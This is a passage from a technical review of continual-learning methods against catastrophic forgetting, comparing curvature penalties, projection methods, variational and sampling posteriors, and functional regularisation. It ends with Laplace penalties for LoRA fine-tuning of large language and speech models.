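These methods lack the term $-(\theta-\mu)$, so training stops only where the new task's gradient is zero or the projection blocks it completely. In the one-weight example from the first section, dividing task B's gradient by task A's curvature slows the weight down, but with enough training it still reaches B's minimum and the model forgets A. NCL stops close to A's minimum, at the same point as joint training. Strict projection would prevent the drift, but Hess and colleagues point out that it leaves each new task a smaller space to learn in and works poorly when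 tasks have similar inputs.

### Results in feedforward networks

Kao and colleagues compared NCL with OWM and with EWC and K-FAC penalties on split MNIST and on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 400 units. The CIFAR network had two layers of 2,000 units on top of convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. The table gives the average accuracy (%) at the end of the sequence, over 20 random seeds for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-100.

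| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR, task | CIFAR, domain | CIFAR, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.58 | 59.47 | 19.88 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 98.67 | 63.44 | 20.08 | 75.38 | 19.97 | 7.74 |
| K-FAC penalty | 99.04 | 67.86 | 19.99 | 76.61 | 26.57 | 7.59 |
| OWM | 99.36 | 87.46 | 80.73 | 77.07 | 28.51 | 29.23 |
| NCL, untuned | 99.53 | 84.90 | 47.49 | 77.88 | 32.81 | 16.63 |
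| NCL | 99.55 | 91.48 | 69.31 | 78.38 | 38.79 | 26.36 |
| Joint training | 99.69 | 98.69 | 98.32 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

With a separate head per task, all four methods that protect against forgetting score within 3 points of one another. In the domain-incremental setting, NCL beats the K-FAC penalty by 24 points on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-100, although both minimise the same kind of objective. In the class-incremental setting, the penalties do no better than training without protection, and OWM beats NCL by 11 points on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-100.

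Each method had one tuned hyperparameter, which was λ for the penalties, α for OWM, and the precision of the initial prior, $p_w^2$, for NCL. These were chosen on a random seed not used for evaluation, and the learning rates were fixed. The penalties used Adam, while NCL and OWM used gradient descent with momentum, so the table compares whole training procedures, not just the effect of multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$.

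The tuned prior also suggests that the pull back to the anchor contributed little in the domain-incremental tests. According to the paper's pseudocode, each step shrinks the distance from the anchor by a fraction $\gamma p_w^2$, or about ten times that with the momentum used. In these tests, $\gamma$ was 0.05 and the best $p_w^2$ was $10^{-7}$. The 2,000 steps per task on MNIST would undo about 0.01% of any movement away from the anchor, and the 5,000 on CIFAR-100 about 0.025%. NCL was therefore almost a pure projection method in the tests where it gained most. Its lead over OWM there probably came from the factor $G$, which OWM ignores.

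### Recurrent networks and the part played by Adam

Both experiments with recurrent networks were task-incremental. In one, a network of 256 units learned six tasks from neuroscience, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus or in the mirrored direction, sometimes after a delay. In the other, a network of 30 units learned 15 tasks, each of which was to distinguish two digits drawn as sequences of pen strokes.

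With λ = 1, the K-FAC penalty's error was too large to fit on the charts. On the neuroscience tasks, the penalty matched the projection methods with λ between 100 and 1,000, but on the pen strokes a larger λ helped only partly. NCL had the lowest average error on both sets of tasks. Kao and colleagues tuned α for NCL, OWM and DOWM, and λ for the penalty.

They suspected that a large λ helps partly because Adam takes smaller steps in weights whose recent squared gradients are large. With a large λ, the penalty dominates those gradients, so Adam takes smaller steps in the weights that matter to old tasks, much as NCL does.

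To test this, they set λ separately for the gradient and for the scaling in Adam. A large λ for the scaling, with λ = 1 for the gradient, was enough to prevent the severe forgetting. Using a large λ only for the gradient helped less. So the best λ in these networks partly reflected the optimiser rather than how well the Gaussian fitted the posterior.

But this can't explain every λ above 1. Ritter and colleagues found a best λ of 3 in their permuted MNIST experiments, where gradient descent with momentum worked better than Adam for the Laplace penalties.

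### Step sizes that make training diverge

A stiff penalty can also make training unstable. The gradient of the penalty is $\Lambda(\theta-\mu)$, so one step of plain gradient descent on the penalty alone, with learning rate $\gamma$, multiplies the distance from the anchor $\mu$ by $1-\gamma h$ along an eigenvector of $\Lambda$ with curvature $h$. When $\gamma$ exceeds $2/h$, this factor falls below −1 and training diverges. With $h=100$, a learning rate of 0.01 returns the weight to the anchor in one step. A rate of 0.03 gives a factor of −2, so the weight overshoots the anchor and its distance from it doubles with every step.

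The largest curvature limits the learning rate for the whole network. The new task's curvature adds to the penalty's, and momentum changes the constant in the limit, which is about $1.36/h$ for Nesterov momentum of 0.9. Multiplying the penalty by λ lowers the limit by up to a factor of λ, which fits Salari's finding that training diverged at λ = 100,000.

Ritter and colleagues had to cut their learning rates for this reason. On disjoint MNIST they started at 0.1 and, for the second task, divided that by about λ/10 with K-FAC and λ/1,000 with the diagonal penalty. With λ = 10,000, this gives a rate of about 0.0001 for K-FAC and 0.01 for the diagonal penalty.

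K-FAC needs the larger cut in step size because it represents directions in which many weights act together. If a layer has 100 inputs that always equal 1, and the output's curvature is 1, every diagonal entry is 1 but the curvature along the direction that raises all 100 weights together is 100. The diagonal penalty has a curvature of only 1 in that direction, so it permits steps up to 100 times as large.

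On permuted MNIST they also divided the initial learning rate for task $t$ by $1+kt$. They searched for a good $k$ at each value of λ, because the objective otherwise tended to diverge towards the end of the sequence, particularly with K-FAC. If every task adds a similar amount of curvature in the stiffest direction, one would expect the largest stable learning rate to fall like $1/t$.

These cuts to the learning rate slow learning in every direction, including those the old tasks don't use. Suppose the stiffest direction has a curvature of 10,000 and the new task has to move the weights along one with a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 1/10,000, covering 63% of the distance to the minimum takes 10,000 steps. Poor accuracy on a new task at high λ may therefore mean that training stopped too early, not that the minimum of the penalized loss is a bad solution for the task.

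NCL avoids the problem because its pull back to the anchor has the same strength in every direction. Without the new task's loss, the pull is stable for any γ below 2, however large Λ becomes. With that loss included, the limit on γ depends on the new task's curvature divided by the old precision, so it loosens as precision accumulates. But NCL has to invert Λ, and in directions that no old task has constrained, only the prior and the constant α keep the inverse from growing too large.

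### Fisher-orthogonal projection

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with natural gradient descent. It builds on orthogonal gradient descent (Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020), which stores some gradients from each old task and removes from every new gradient the part that lies along them, so that, to first order, the stored outputs do not change. Orthogonal gradient descent uses Euclidean angles, whereas Garg and colleagues want to measure angles with the Fisher information. Yadav and colleagues (2025) had earlier projected first and then multiplied by the inverse Fisher, which lowered performance. The multiplication generally spoils the projection by turning the step back towards the stored gradients.

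Let $g$ be the new task's gradient, $K$ the matrix whose columns are the stored gradients, and $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ the Fisher matrices of the old and new tasks. The step, which training subtracts from the weights, is

$$v=\eta\,\frac{F_{\text{new}}^{-1}Pg}{\sqrt{g^\top P^\top F_{\text{new}}^{-1}Pg}},\qquad P=I-F_{\text{old}}K\left(K^\top F_{\text{old}}F_{\text{new}}^{-1}F_{\text{old}}K\right)^{-1}K^\top F_{\text{old}}.$$

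The denominator fixes the step's length at η, measured with the new task's Fisher matrix. The method stores 80 gradients per task and keeps only the diagonals of the two Fisher matrices. Like OWM, it does not pull the weights towards an anchor.

The formula does not make the step orthogonal to the old gradients in the Fisher sense, because the derivation approximates the raw gradient $g$ where it should approximate the natural gradient $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}g$. A model with one weight shows the error. If $F_{\text{old}}$ and the stored gradient are both 1 and $F_{\text{new}}$ is $f$, an orthogonal step must be zero, since the only direction is protected. The printed formula gives $P=1-f$, so a small $f$ leaves the gradient almost unchanged and an $f$ above 1 reverses it. Multiplying the last $F_{\text{old}}$ in $P$ by $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$ on the right would correct this.

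Garg and colleagues tested the method over five runs on sequences of five tasks (ten tasks for split CIFAR-100). In their charts, it beat orthogonal gradient descent on every benchmark except permuted MNIST, where it did poorly. EWC did about as well as the method on rotated MNIST and nearly as well on split CIFAR-100. Natural gradient descent without the projection did badly on most benchmarks, so the projection helps in practice, even in this form. Training with the method took 40% to 80% longer than with EWC or orthogonal gradient descent.

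The search for EWC's λ covered only 10, 50, 100 and 400. The best value was 400 on split MNIST and 10 on permuted and rotated MNIST, so a wider search might have improved EWC on all three. The comparison also leaves out NCL and the K-FAC penalty, so it does not show whether stored gradients protect old tasks better than a Kronecker-factored precision matrix.

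## Tests with more accurate posteriors

Even an exact curvature matrix describes the posterior only near the weights where it was computed. If this limitation causes forgetting, a posterior approximation accurate over a wider region should reduce forgetting. Researchers have tested this with better-fitted Gaussians and, for very small networks, with samples from the posterior itself.

### Fitting the Gaussian over a region

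Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, keep the recursion of online Laplace but choose the Gaussian differently. Their method, VCL, looks for the Gaussian $q_t$ with the smallest KL divergence from the product of the old Gaussian $q_{t-1}$ and the new task's likelihood. This is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q_t}\left[\log p(D_t\mid\theta)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q_t\,\Vert\,q_{t-1}\right).$$

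The first term rewards Gaussians whose typical weights predict the new data well. The second keeps the new Gaussian close to the old one, and the part of it that involves the means is the familiar quadratic penalty, $\frac12(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})^\top\Lambda_{t-1}(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})$. Setting the derivative with respect to the covariance to zero gives the precision:

$$\Lambda_t=\Lambda_{t-1}+\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q_t}\left[H_t(\theta)\right].$$

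Online Laplace adds the Hessian at one point, while VCL adds the average Hessian over the region the Gaussian covers. VCL has no λ to tune, and in practice it uses a diagonal Gaussian, as EWC does.

The Laplace and variational Gaussians differ for the one-weight classifier with ten examples, nine of them with label 1. The Laplace Gaussian has its mean at the minimum of the loss, 2.20, and its precision is the curvature there, 0.90. With no weight decay, the variational Gaussian has a mean of about 2.65 and a precision of about 0.80, because the loss rises more slowly to the right of the minimum than to the left. The table gives every change relative to the minimum of the loss.

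| Distance moved from the minimum | True rise in loss | Laplace penalty | Variational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.94 | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| −1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| +2 | 1.10 | 1.80 | 0.87 |

The variational penalty works better when later tasks move the weights far, and worse when they move them only slightly.

On ten permuted MNIST tasks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, VCL averaged 90% accuracy, against 84% for EWC and 86% for synaptic intelligence. On split MNIST with separate heads, VCL scored 97.0%, against 63.1% for EWC and 98.9% for synaptic intelligence. The EWC score on split MNIST is suspiciously low. In the comparisons in earlier sections, somewhat larger networks scored about 99% with EWC and over 80% with no penalty. Nguyen and colleagues searched over λ and found that values near 1 did well, so the low score probably comes from something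 in their implementation.

VCL's early scores were also too low, partly because its optimisation was unfinished. In *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning*, Swaroop, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) trained it for much longer, because it was still improving very slowly when it seemed to have stopped. They also started every task with small random means and small variances. These changes raised accuracy to about 93% on permuted MNIST, where joint training of the same model reached 97%, and to 98.4% on split MNIST.

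### Between the variational and Laplace posteriors

Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, connect the two approaches by multiplying the KL term by a number β. VCL is the case β = 1, and online EWC appears as β shrinks to zero. The argument has three steps:

1. With the factor β, the best precision becomes $\Lambda_t=\Lambda_{t-1}+\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{q_t}[H_t(\theta)]$. A small β makes it very large, so the Gaussian narrows around its mean.
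2. Over such a narrow Gaussian, the average Hessian is simply the Hessian at the mean. After $t-1$ tasks the precision is therefore $\frac1\beta\sum_{k<t}H_k+\Lambda_0$, where $\Lambda_0$ is the original prior's precision.
3. The objective multiplies the penalty on the mean by β, which cancels the $1/\beta$ and leaves $\frac12(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})^\top\left(\sum_{k<t}H_k+\beta\Lambda_0\right)(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})$.

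As β goes to zero, the last expression becomes the online Laplace penalty without its weight-decay term. With diagonal Gaussians this is online EWC, except that online EWC uses the Fisher information in place of the Hessian. With Kronecker-factored Gaussians it is the method of Ritter and colleagues. β sets how wide a region the curvature is averaged over, but not how strong the penalty is. To control the strength, Loo and colleagues multiply the data-dependent part of the old precision by a separate factor, λ. They report that online EWC typically works best with λ between 10 and 1,000.

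*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* compares the methods on five task-incremental benchmarks. Two consist of handwritten mathematical characters with only 16 training examples per class, and their tasks are similar in one and very different in the other. The table gives the final average accuracy in per cent. GVCL is the generalised method, with β between 0.05 and 0.2. The last column gives results with an added scale and shift for every hidden unit (or convolutional filter), learned separately for each task.

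| Benchmark | Online EWC | VCL | GVCL | GVCL with per-task scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, similar tasks | 73.4 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| Characters, different tasks | 56.4 | 45.8 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| Ten two-class tasks from MNIST and Japanese characters | 94.0 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, then five CIFAR-100 tasks | 77.1 | 44.2 | 70.6 | 80.0 |
| Eight image datasets | 62.8 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 80.0 |

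VCL did worse than online EWC on four of the five benchmarks, so averaging the curvature over a wider region did not generally reduce forgetting. GVCL did much better than both on the small datasets, where a method that trains a single set of weights overfits.

On the two larger benchmarks, GVCL performed worse than online EWC, which is in theory a special case of GVCL. Loo and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, because small values of β make training very hard. On a logistic regression with three parameters, GVCL approached the online EWC solution as β fell, but at β = 0.0001 it needed 100,000 steps and 17 minutes, compared with 1.7 minutes at β = 1. With a higher learning rate or fewer steps, it reached a different solution.

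Variational training also wastes capacity. When a hidden unit contributes little, the KL term returns its incoming weights to the broad prior, which makes the unit noisy. Training then pushes the unit's bias far enough below zero to switch it off. The bias has a low variance, so the penalty holds it there and later tasks cannot use the unit. With per-task scaling, a task can switch off a unit without changing the shared bias. This raised accuracy by more than 10 points on average for VCL and GVCL, but by only 2.2 points for online EWC. It requires the task identity at test time.

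### Sampling the posterior of a small network

A diagonal Gaussian is a crude approximation to the posterior, however it is fitted. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) avoided that restriction by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and simulates a ball rolling over it with repeated random kicks. In the long run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. HMC is much too slow for ordinary networks but is the standard of accuracy for small ones. It also doesn't rely on gradient descent to find the right minimum. Kao and colleagues showed that gradient descent can fail to do this even when the old posterior is exact.

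With two inputs and ten hidden units, the network had only a few dozen weights. It learned five tasks in sequence, each to separate circles from squares in one part of a plane. All tasks shared the same output, which makes this a domain-incremental test. For each task, Kessler and colleagues ran 20 HMC chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each and kept the next 10,000.

HMC requires the prior for the next task as a formula it can differentiate, not as a list of samples, so they fitted a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of several Gaussians) to the samples and used it as the prior. They chose the number of components on held-out samples. They also tried normalising flows, a more flexible kind of density model, but those were unstable.

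The network still forgot. Over ten random seeds, HMC with the mixture prior did no noticeably better than VCL with a shared output, although the same network reached 100% test accuracy when it trained on all five tasks together. A second set of five toy tasks gave similar results. Kessler and colleagues checked the obvious explanations and found that the chains had converged, the effective number of independent samples was similar to that in other HMC work on small networks, and weights drawn from the mixture were as accurate on the current task as the HMC samples.

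That last check does not test the mixture in the region that matters for task 2. Suppose that one millionth of the posterior after task 1 lies in a region where the network can also solve task 2. The 20 chains produce 200,000 samples, of which only 0.2 on average fall in that region, so there is almost nothing to fit the mixture to there. Suppose also that task 2 has 100 examples, and that weights in the region give each example a probability of 0.99, while all other weights give 0.5. The likelihood favours the region by a factor of $(0.99/0.5)^{100}$, more than $10^{29}$, so nearly all of the exact posterior after task 2 lies there. If the mixture underestimates the density there by a large enough factor, the second round of HMC samples elsewhere, even though the mixture's accuracy on task 1 would be perfect.

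Kessler and colleagues likewise write that the mixture removes probability mass from areas of weight space that the new task needs. HMC was therefore close to exact only for the first task, and every later posterior included the error of the fitted prior. The experiment shows that a posterior with several peaks, fitted to good samples of a tiny network, was no better in practice than a diagonal Gaussian. This is discouraging for larger networks, where the usual hope is a modest improvement on the diagonal Gaussian. The experiment doesn't show that exact Bayesian updating forgets, because by Bayes' rule exact updating would give the joint posterior, which solved all five tasks.

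### Exact inference in the wrong model

Exact inference can also leave a model that does badly on old tasks, if no setting of its parameters does well on all of them. Kessler and colleagues give an example with one parameter, a mean θ. Each observation is θ plus Gaussian noise, and the prior on θ is Gaussian, so the exact posterior has a simple formula and needs no approximation. Task 1's data centre on −1 and task 2's on +1. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ observations and a weak prior, the posterior mean ends at about

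$$\frac{n_2-n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

With 110 observations from each task, the estimate moves to −1 during task 1 and back to 0 during task 2, where it is wrong by 1 on both tasks. With 20 observations from task 1 and 200 from task 2, it ends at about +0.82, so it is wrong by 1.82 on task 1 and by 0.18 on task 2.

The estimate is correct under the model, since it is the single mean that best explains all 220 observations. It would be the same if the 200 observations had come first, or if the learner had seen all the data at once. The problem is that the model is misspecified, meaning that no value of θ describes the data. A model with two means could describe them.

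Average accuracy counts every task equally, but a Bayesian learner gives more weight to tasks with more data. When it must compromise between tasks, it will therefore sacrifice the small ones, which is correct by the Bayesian standard.

Kessler and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by deriving a per-weight update in which a large new dataset outweighs the prior. However, they assume that the best weights drift at random from one observation to the next and shrink slightly each time. Under this assumption, a learner should discount old data, so the assumption causes some of the forgetting.

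Training a network on all the tasks jointly is an easy way to test whether it is misspecified. Kessler and colleagues did this for the toy tasks, so misspecification cannot explain that failure. A real continual learner cannot run the test because it doesn't yet have data from the later tasks.

### What separate output layers hide

If weight-space posteriors are this fragile, the good scores of VCL and EWC on split MNIST need another explanation. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, traced them to the use of a separate output head for each pair of digits. Every method they tried succeeded in that setup, but when all the pairs shared one layer of ten outputs, VCL and EWC classified only the most recent pair correctly.

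In a third version, they trained with the shared output layer but, at test time, ignored all outputs except the two for the correct pair. Every method succeeded again, so the networks could still tell a 0 from a 1 after learning the other digits. But they had lost the ability to rank a 1 above a 7, which is unnecessary when the correct pair is given.

Kessler and colleagues conclude that separate output heads, rather than the posterior, preserved what VCL had learned. In their experiments, VCL's accuracy on split MNIST was 33% with a shared output layer, compared with the 97% that Nguyen and colleagues reported with separate heads. On the toy tasks, VCL with separate heads clearly beat HMC with a shared output. Including HMC with separate heads would make the comparison cleaner, but VCL and HMC did about equally badly with a shared output.

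Farquhar and Gal also object to permuted MNIST, on which almost every method does well. Images from a new permutation look unlike anything the network has seen, so its first predictions for them are uncertain. In practice, new tasks tend to resemble old ones, and the network's first predictions are then confident but wrong, which makes them harder to correct without losing accuracy on the old classes.

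### Holding outputs fixed instead of weights

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, argue that weights are the wrong thing to constrain. Many different weights give the same outputs, and weights close to the old ones can still give different outputs. Their method, FROMP, stores a few inputs from each old task and penalises changes in the network's predictions on them. This is called functional regularisation. For old task $s$, the penalty is

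$$\frac\tau2\left[m_s(\theta)-m_s^{\text{old}}\right]^\top K_s^{-1}\left[m_s(\theta)-m_s^{\text{old}}\right].$$

Here $m_s$ lists the predicted probabilities at the stored inputs, and $K_s$ is their covariance under the Laplace posterior. A prediction that the old data determined well has a small variance, so the penalty for changing it is larger. τ has the same role as λ.

A model whose outputs are linear in its weights shows how this relates to the penalties in the earlier sections. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the stored outputs with respect to the weights, and let the weights change by δ. The outputs change by $J\delta$, their covariance is $J\Lambda^{-1}J^\top$, and the penalty with τ = 1 is

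$$\tfrac12(J\delta)^\top\left(J\Lambda^{-1}J^\top\right)^{-1}(J\delta).$$

If there are as many independent stored outputs as weights, $J$ is invertible and this reduces to $\frac12\delta^\top\Lambda\delta$, the ordinary Laplace penalty. With fewer stored outputs, it equals the smallest Laplace penalty among all weight changes that have the same effect on those outputs as $\delta$. Changes that don't affect the stored outputs are not penalized.

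The two penalties differ when the network is not linear, because FROMP recomputes the predictions at every step instead of relying on an old quadratic approximation. Suppose a later task lowers the logit of the earlier classifier, which had 99% confidence, by 5. The loss rises by 0.91, but the Fisher penalty is only 0.12. If FROMP has stored that example, the prediction falls from 0.99 to 0.40 and the penalty, with τ = 1 and no weight decay, is $0.59^2/(2\times0.0099)\approx17.6$. FROMP therefore overestimates the rise in loss by a factor of about 19, while the Fisher penalty underestimates it by a factor of about seven, so FROMP's error discourages changes to the old prediction.

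FROMP stores the inputs with the largest $p(1-p)$, where the network is least certain, which are usually near the boundary between classes. The choice of inputs matters most when few are stored. On CIFAR-10 followed by five CIFAR-100 tasks, ten chosen examples per task gave an average accuracy of 70%, and ten random ones gave 45%. With larger memories, FROMP forgot about as much as EWC on this benchmark, with a backward transfer of −2.6 points against −2.3, but it learned new tasks better. Its accuracy on each new task was 6.1 points higher than that of a network trained on the task alone, while EWC gained only 0.2. One would expect this difference if a weight penalty restricts changes that have no effect on old predictions.

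FROMP computes derivatives for all the stored inputs at every training step, so its computation grows with the number of tasks. With 200 stored images per task on permuted MNIST, each step on the tenth task includes 1,800 stored images. FROMP also inverts $K_s$ for each old task once per new task. To keep the computation manageable, it uses a diagonal Λ and ignores covariances between tasks. Its main drawback is that it keeps old data, so it cannot be used where privacy rules forbid this.

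### The Bayesian reply

Most of these results are compatible with the Bayesian approach. Exact updating gives the joint posterior given all the tasks' data, so forgetting must come from a poor approximation or a model that cannot fit all the tasks. Deep networks require some approximation, but researchers can choose where to make it.

Functional regularisation is one such choice, and it is still Bayesian. Pan and colleagues derive FROMP from the variational objective by replacing its term for the old weight posterior with one for the old predictions. Earlier, in *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2019), Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues treated the last layer's weights as random, which turns the network into a distribution over functions. They stored an approximate posterior over each task's function at a few inputs. They describe this as combining rehearsal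 with sequential Bayesian inference.

Another choice is to approximate less of the data. Nguyen and colleagues keep a small set $C$ of old examples, a coreset, out of the Gaussian altogether:

$$p(\theta\mid D_{1:t})\propto p(\theta\mid D_{1:t}\setminus C)\,p(C\mid\theta)\approx\tilde q_t(\theta)\,p(C\mid\theta).$$

The Gaussian $\tilde q_t$ summarises only the discarded examples. VCL includes the stored examples, called the coreset, through their exact likelihood just before testing, so no example counts twice. On permuted MNIST, storing 200 examples per task raised VCL's accuracy from 90% to 93%, and storing 5,000 raised it to 95.5%. But Farquhar and Gal found that the coreset seemed to account for all of VCL's success on split MNIST with a shared output layer.

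They prefer to estimate the old likelihood instead of keeping the old posterior. For each task, their variational generative replay trains a generator of artificial images, returns to the original prior, and trains on generated old data together with the new data. It was the only method to do nearly perfectly on split MNIST with a shared output, but it is much slower than VCL and must store a generator for every task.

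Kessler and colleagues move the inference to a smaller set of parameters. In their method, ProtoCL, an ordinary network maps each image to a vector. Each class is modelled as a Gaussian in that space, and the Gaussian's mean gets an exact Bayesian update. Stored examples keep the network's mapping from drifting. They compared ProtoCL with VCL, FROMP and the variational method of *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (2023), which places the KL term on the network's outputs. They also included HIBNN, a Bayesian network with a richer prior that uses its predictive uncertainty to choose among several output heads. The table gives class-incremental accuracy in per cent over ten seeds. Methods that store examples kept 200 per task.

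| Method | Stored examples | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | No | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| VCL with coreset | Yes | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| HIBNN | No | 85.5 | 43.7 |
| FROMP | Yes | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| Function-space variational inference | Yes | 92.9 | 80.6 |
| ProtoCL | Yes | 93.7 | 82.7 |

Most of the large gains come from methods that store examples. The exception is HIBNN on split MNIST, but it scored much lower on split Fashion-MNIST, with a standard error of 20 points. How a method uses stored examples also matters, since on split MNIST, VCL with a coreset of the same size scored at least 31 points below the other methods that store examples. The comparison has no plain replay baseline, which would mix the stored examples into training, so it doesn't show how much the Bayesian part adds. On split CIFAR-10, ProtoCL took 384 seconds to train and scored 55.8%, while function-space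 variational inference took over 12 hours and scored 50.9%.

Bayesian methods can improve calibration as well as reduce forgetting. On the eight image datasets, GVCL with per-task scaling and a method that learns which units each task may use both reached about 80% accuracy. GVCL's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for the other method.

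## Use on large pretrained models

Developers who adapt a large language model usually download weights that a company has already trained on a huge collection of text (pretraining) and train them further on their own data (fine-tuning). Pretraining is then task A, fine-tuning is task B, and the downloaded weights are the anchor. The derivation of the penalty still holds, but developers usually can't meet its requirements. The company may keep the pretraining data private, and there would be too much of it to process anyway, so developers have to estimate the Fisher information from other text that resembles it. The downloaded weights also may not be at a minimum of the pretraining loss.

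For large pretrained models, Bayes' rule is also a poor guide to the penalty strength λ. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) put the training data of Llama 3, Meta's language model, at 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). If the code averages both the Fisher information and the new loss, the derivation sets λ to the ratio of the two dataset sizes. For fine-tuning on WikiText-103, a set of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, λ would be about 146,000. That value is right for someone who wants the best model of all the text combined, where the new data has little influence. But people usually fine-tune a model because they care about the new data in particular, so they have to choose λ according to how much old ability they are willing to give up.

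Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CrispEdit* that developers usually stop training a language model before it converges, so the gradient term that the Laplace approximation drops is not zero. They therefore measure the change in the old loss minus the part that is linear in the network's outputs, a quantity called a Bregman divergence. Its second-order expansion has no gradient term, and the matrix in its quadratic term is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix.

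For example, the earlier classifier has one weight and ten examples, nine of them with label 1. If training stopped at a weight of 1 instead of 2.2, lowering the weight by 1 would raise the loss by 2.80, while raising it by 1 would lower the loss by 0.86. The Gauss–Newton penalty is 0.98 for both changes. The penalty preserves the model's old predictions, including those that more training would have improved.

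### Storage for a large layer

In a language model with several billion weights, a layer might plausibly have 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Its full Fisher block would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up 18 petabytes in single precision. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) rules out a full Fisher because of its computational demands and instead protects the dominant singular directions of the pretrained weights. The table lists less demanding options.

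| Item | Numbers | Per layer weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 67.1 million | 1 | 268 MB |
| Diagonal | 67.1 million | 1 | 268 MB |
| Kronecker factors | 285.2 million | 4.25 | 1.14 GB |
| Adapter weights, rank 16 | 0.33 million | 0.005 | 1.3 MB |
| Diagonal for the adapter | 0.33 million | 0.005 | 1.3 MB |
| Kronecker factors for the adapter | 285.2 million | 4.25 | 1.14 GB |

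The adapter rows refer to LoRA, which freezes the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains only a change $\Delta W=UV$, where $U$ is 4,096 × 16 and $V$ is 16 × 16,384. This cuts the number of trainable weights, and hence the size of the diagonal, by a factor of 205. Each adapter matrix still has one large Kronecker factor, because one of its sides is as long as the layer's. $V$ has a 16,384 × 16,384 input factor and $U$ has a 4,096 × 4,096 output factor. The other two factors are only 16 × 16.

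Low rank does save computation. For a general $\Delta W$, the product $G\,\Delta W A$ takes 1.4 trillion multiplications, as many as passing 20,480 tokens through the layer. With $\Delta W=UV$, the trace in the penalty becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W^\top G\,\Delta W A\right)=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(U^\top GU)(VAV^\top)\right],$$

which takes about 300 times fewer multiplications if one computes the two 16 × 16 matrices first.

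The large factors can also be made smaller by keeping only blocks along the diagonal of each. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an experiment on adding weight changes, described below. Storage fell from about 550 MB to 70 MB, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.1%. Another option is to train fewer weights. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) freezes two outer matrices and trains only a small square core between them. At rank 16 the core has 256 weights, so its full precision matrix has only 65,536 entries. The aim, though, was better-calibrated confidence, not less forgetting.

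### Laplace penalties on adapters

Chen and Garner (2024), in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied the penalty to the whole change $\Delta W$. They used the OPT language models, which were pretrained partly on a public text collection called the Pile, so they could estimate the curvature from 20,000 examples of real pretraining data. They fine-tuned rank-16 adapters on several tasks, including MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and WikiText-103. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, averaged over five runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

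| Penalty | 350M weights, MNLI | 350M, WikiText-103 | 1.3B weights, MNLI | 1.3B, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.40 | 15.40 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| None | 523.7 | 31.74 | 23.55 | 24.32 |
| Uniform | 33.65 | 20.61 | 15.66 | 15.93 |
| Diagonal | 18.67 | 16.87 | 11.72 | 13.45 |
| K-FAC | 17.24 | 16.08 | 11.45 | 11.55 |

On the new tasks, the penalties left MNLI accuracy the same or slightly better and made WikiText-103 perplexity slightly worse. The diagonal Fisher removed most of the forgetting that remained with the uniform penalty, and K-FAC removed some of the rest. Chen and Garner chose λ partly by perplexity on the old data, in steps of a factor of ten, so small differences between the methods mean little. However, the gap on WikiText-103 with the larger model is too big to dismiss for that reason.

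K-FAC's advantage was larger in speech synthesis. Chen and Garner adapted StyleTTS 2, a pretrained model that imitates voices, to one speaker with an Indian accent, using 356 recordings. They scored how closely the synthetic voices matched the real ones for that speaker and for nine others with different accents. For the nine others, the score fell from 0.293 to 0.203 with plain LoRA, to 0.224 with the diagonal penalty and to 0.280 with K-FAC. The score for the target speaker was about 0.65 with both plain LoRA and K-FAC. Twenty listeners who rated a subset of the voices heard a clear benefit from K-FAC for the other speakers, but almost none from the diagonal penalty.

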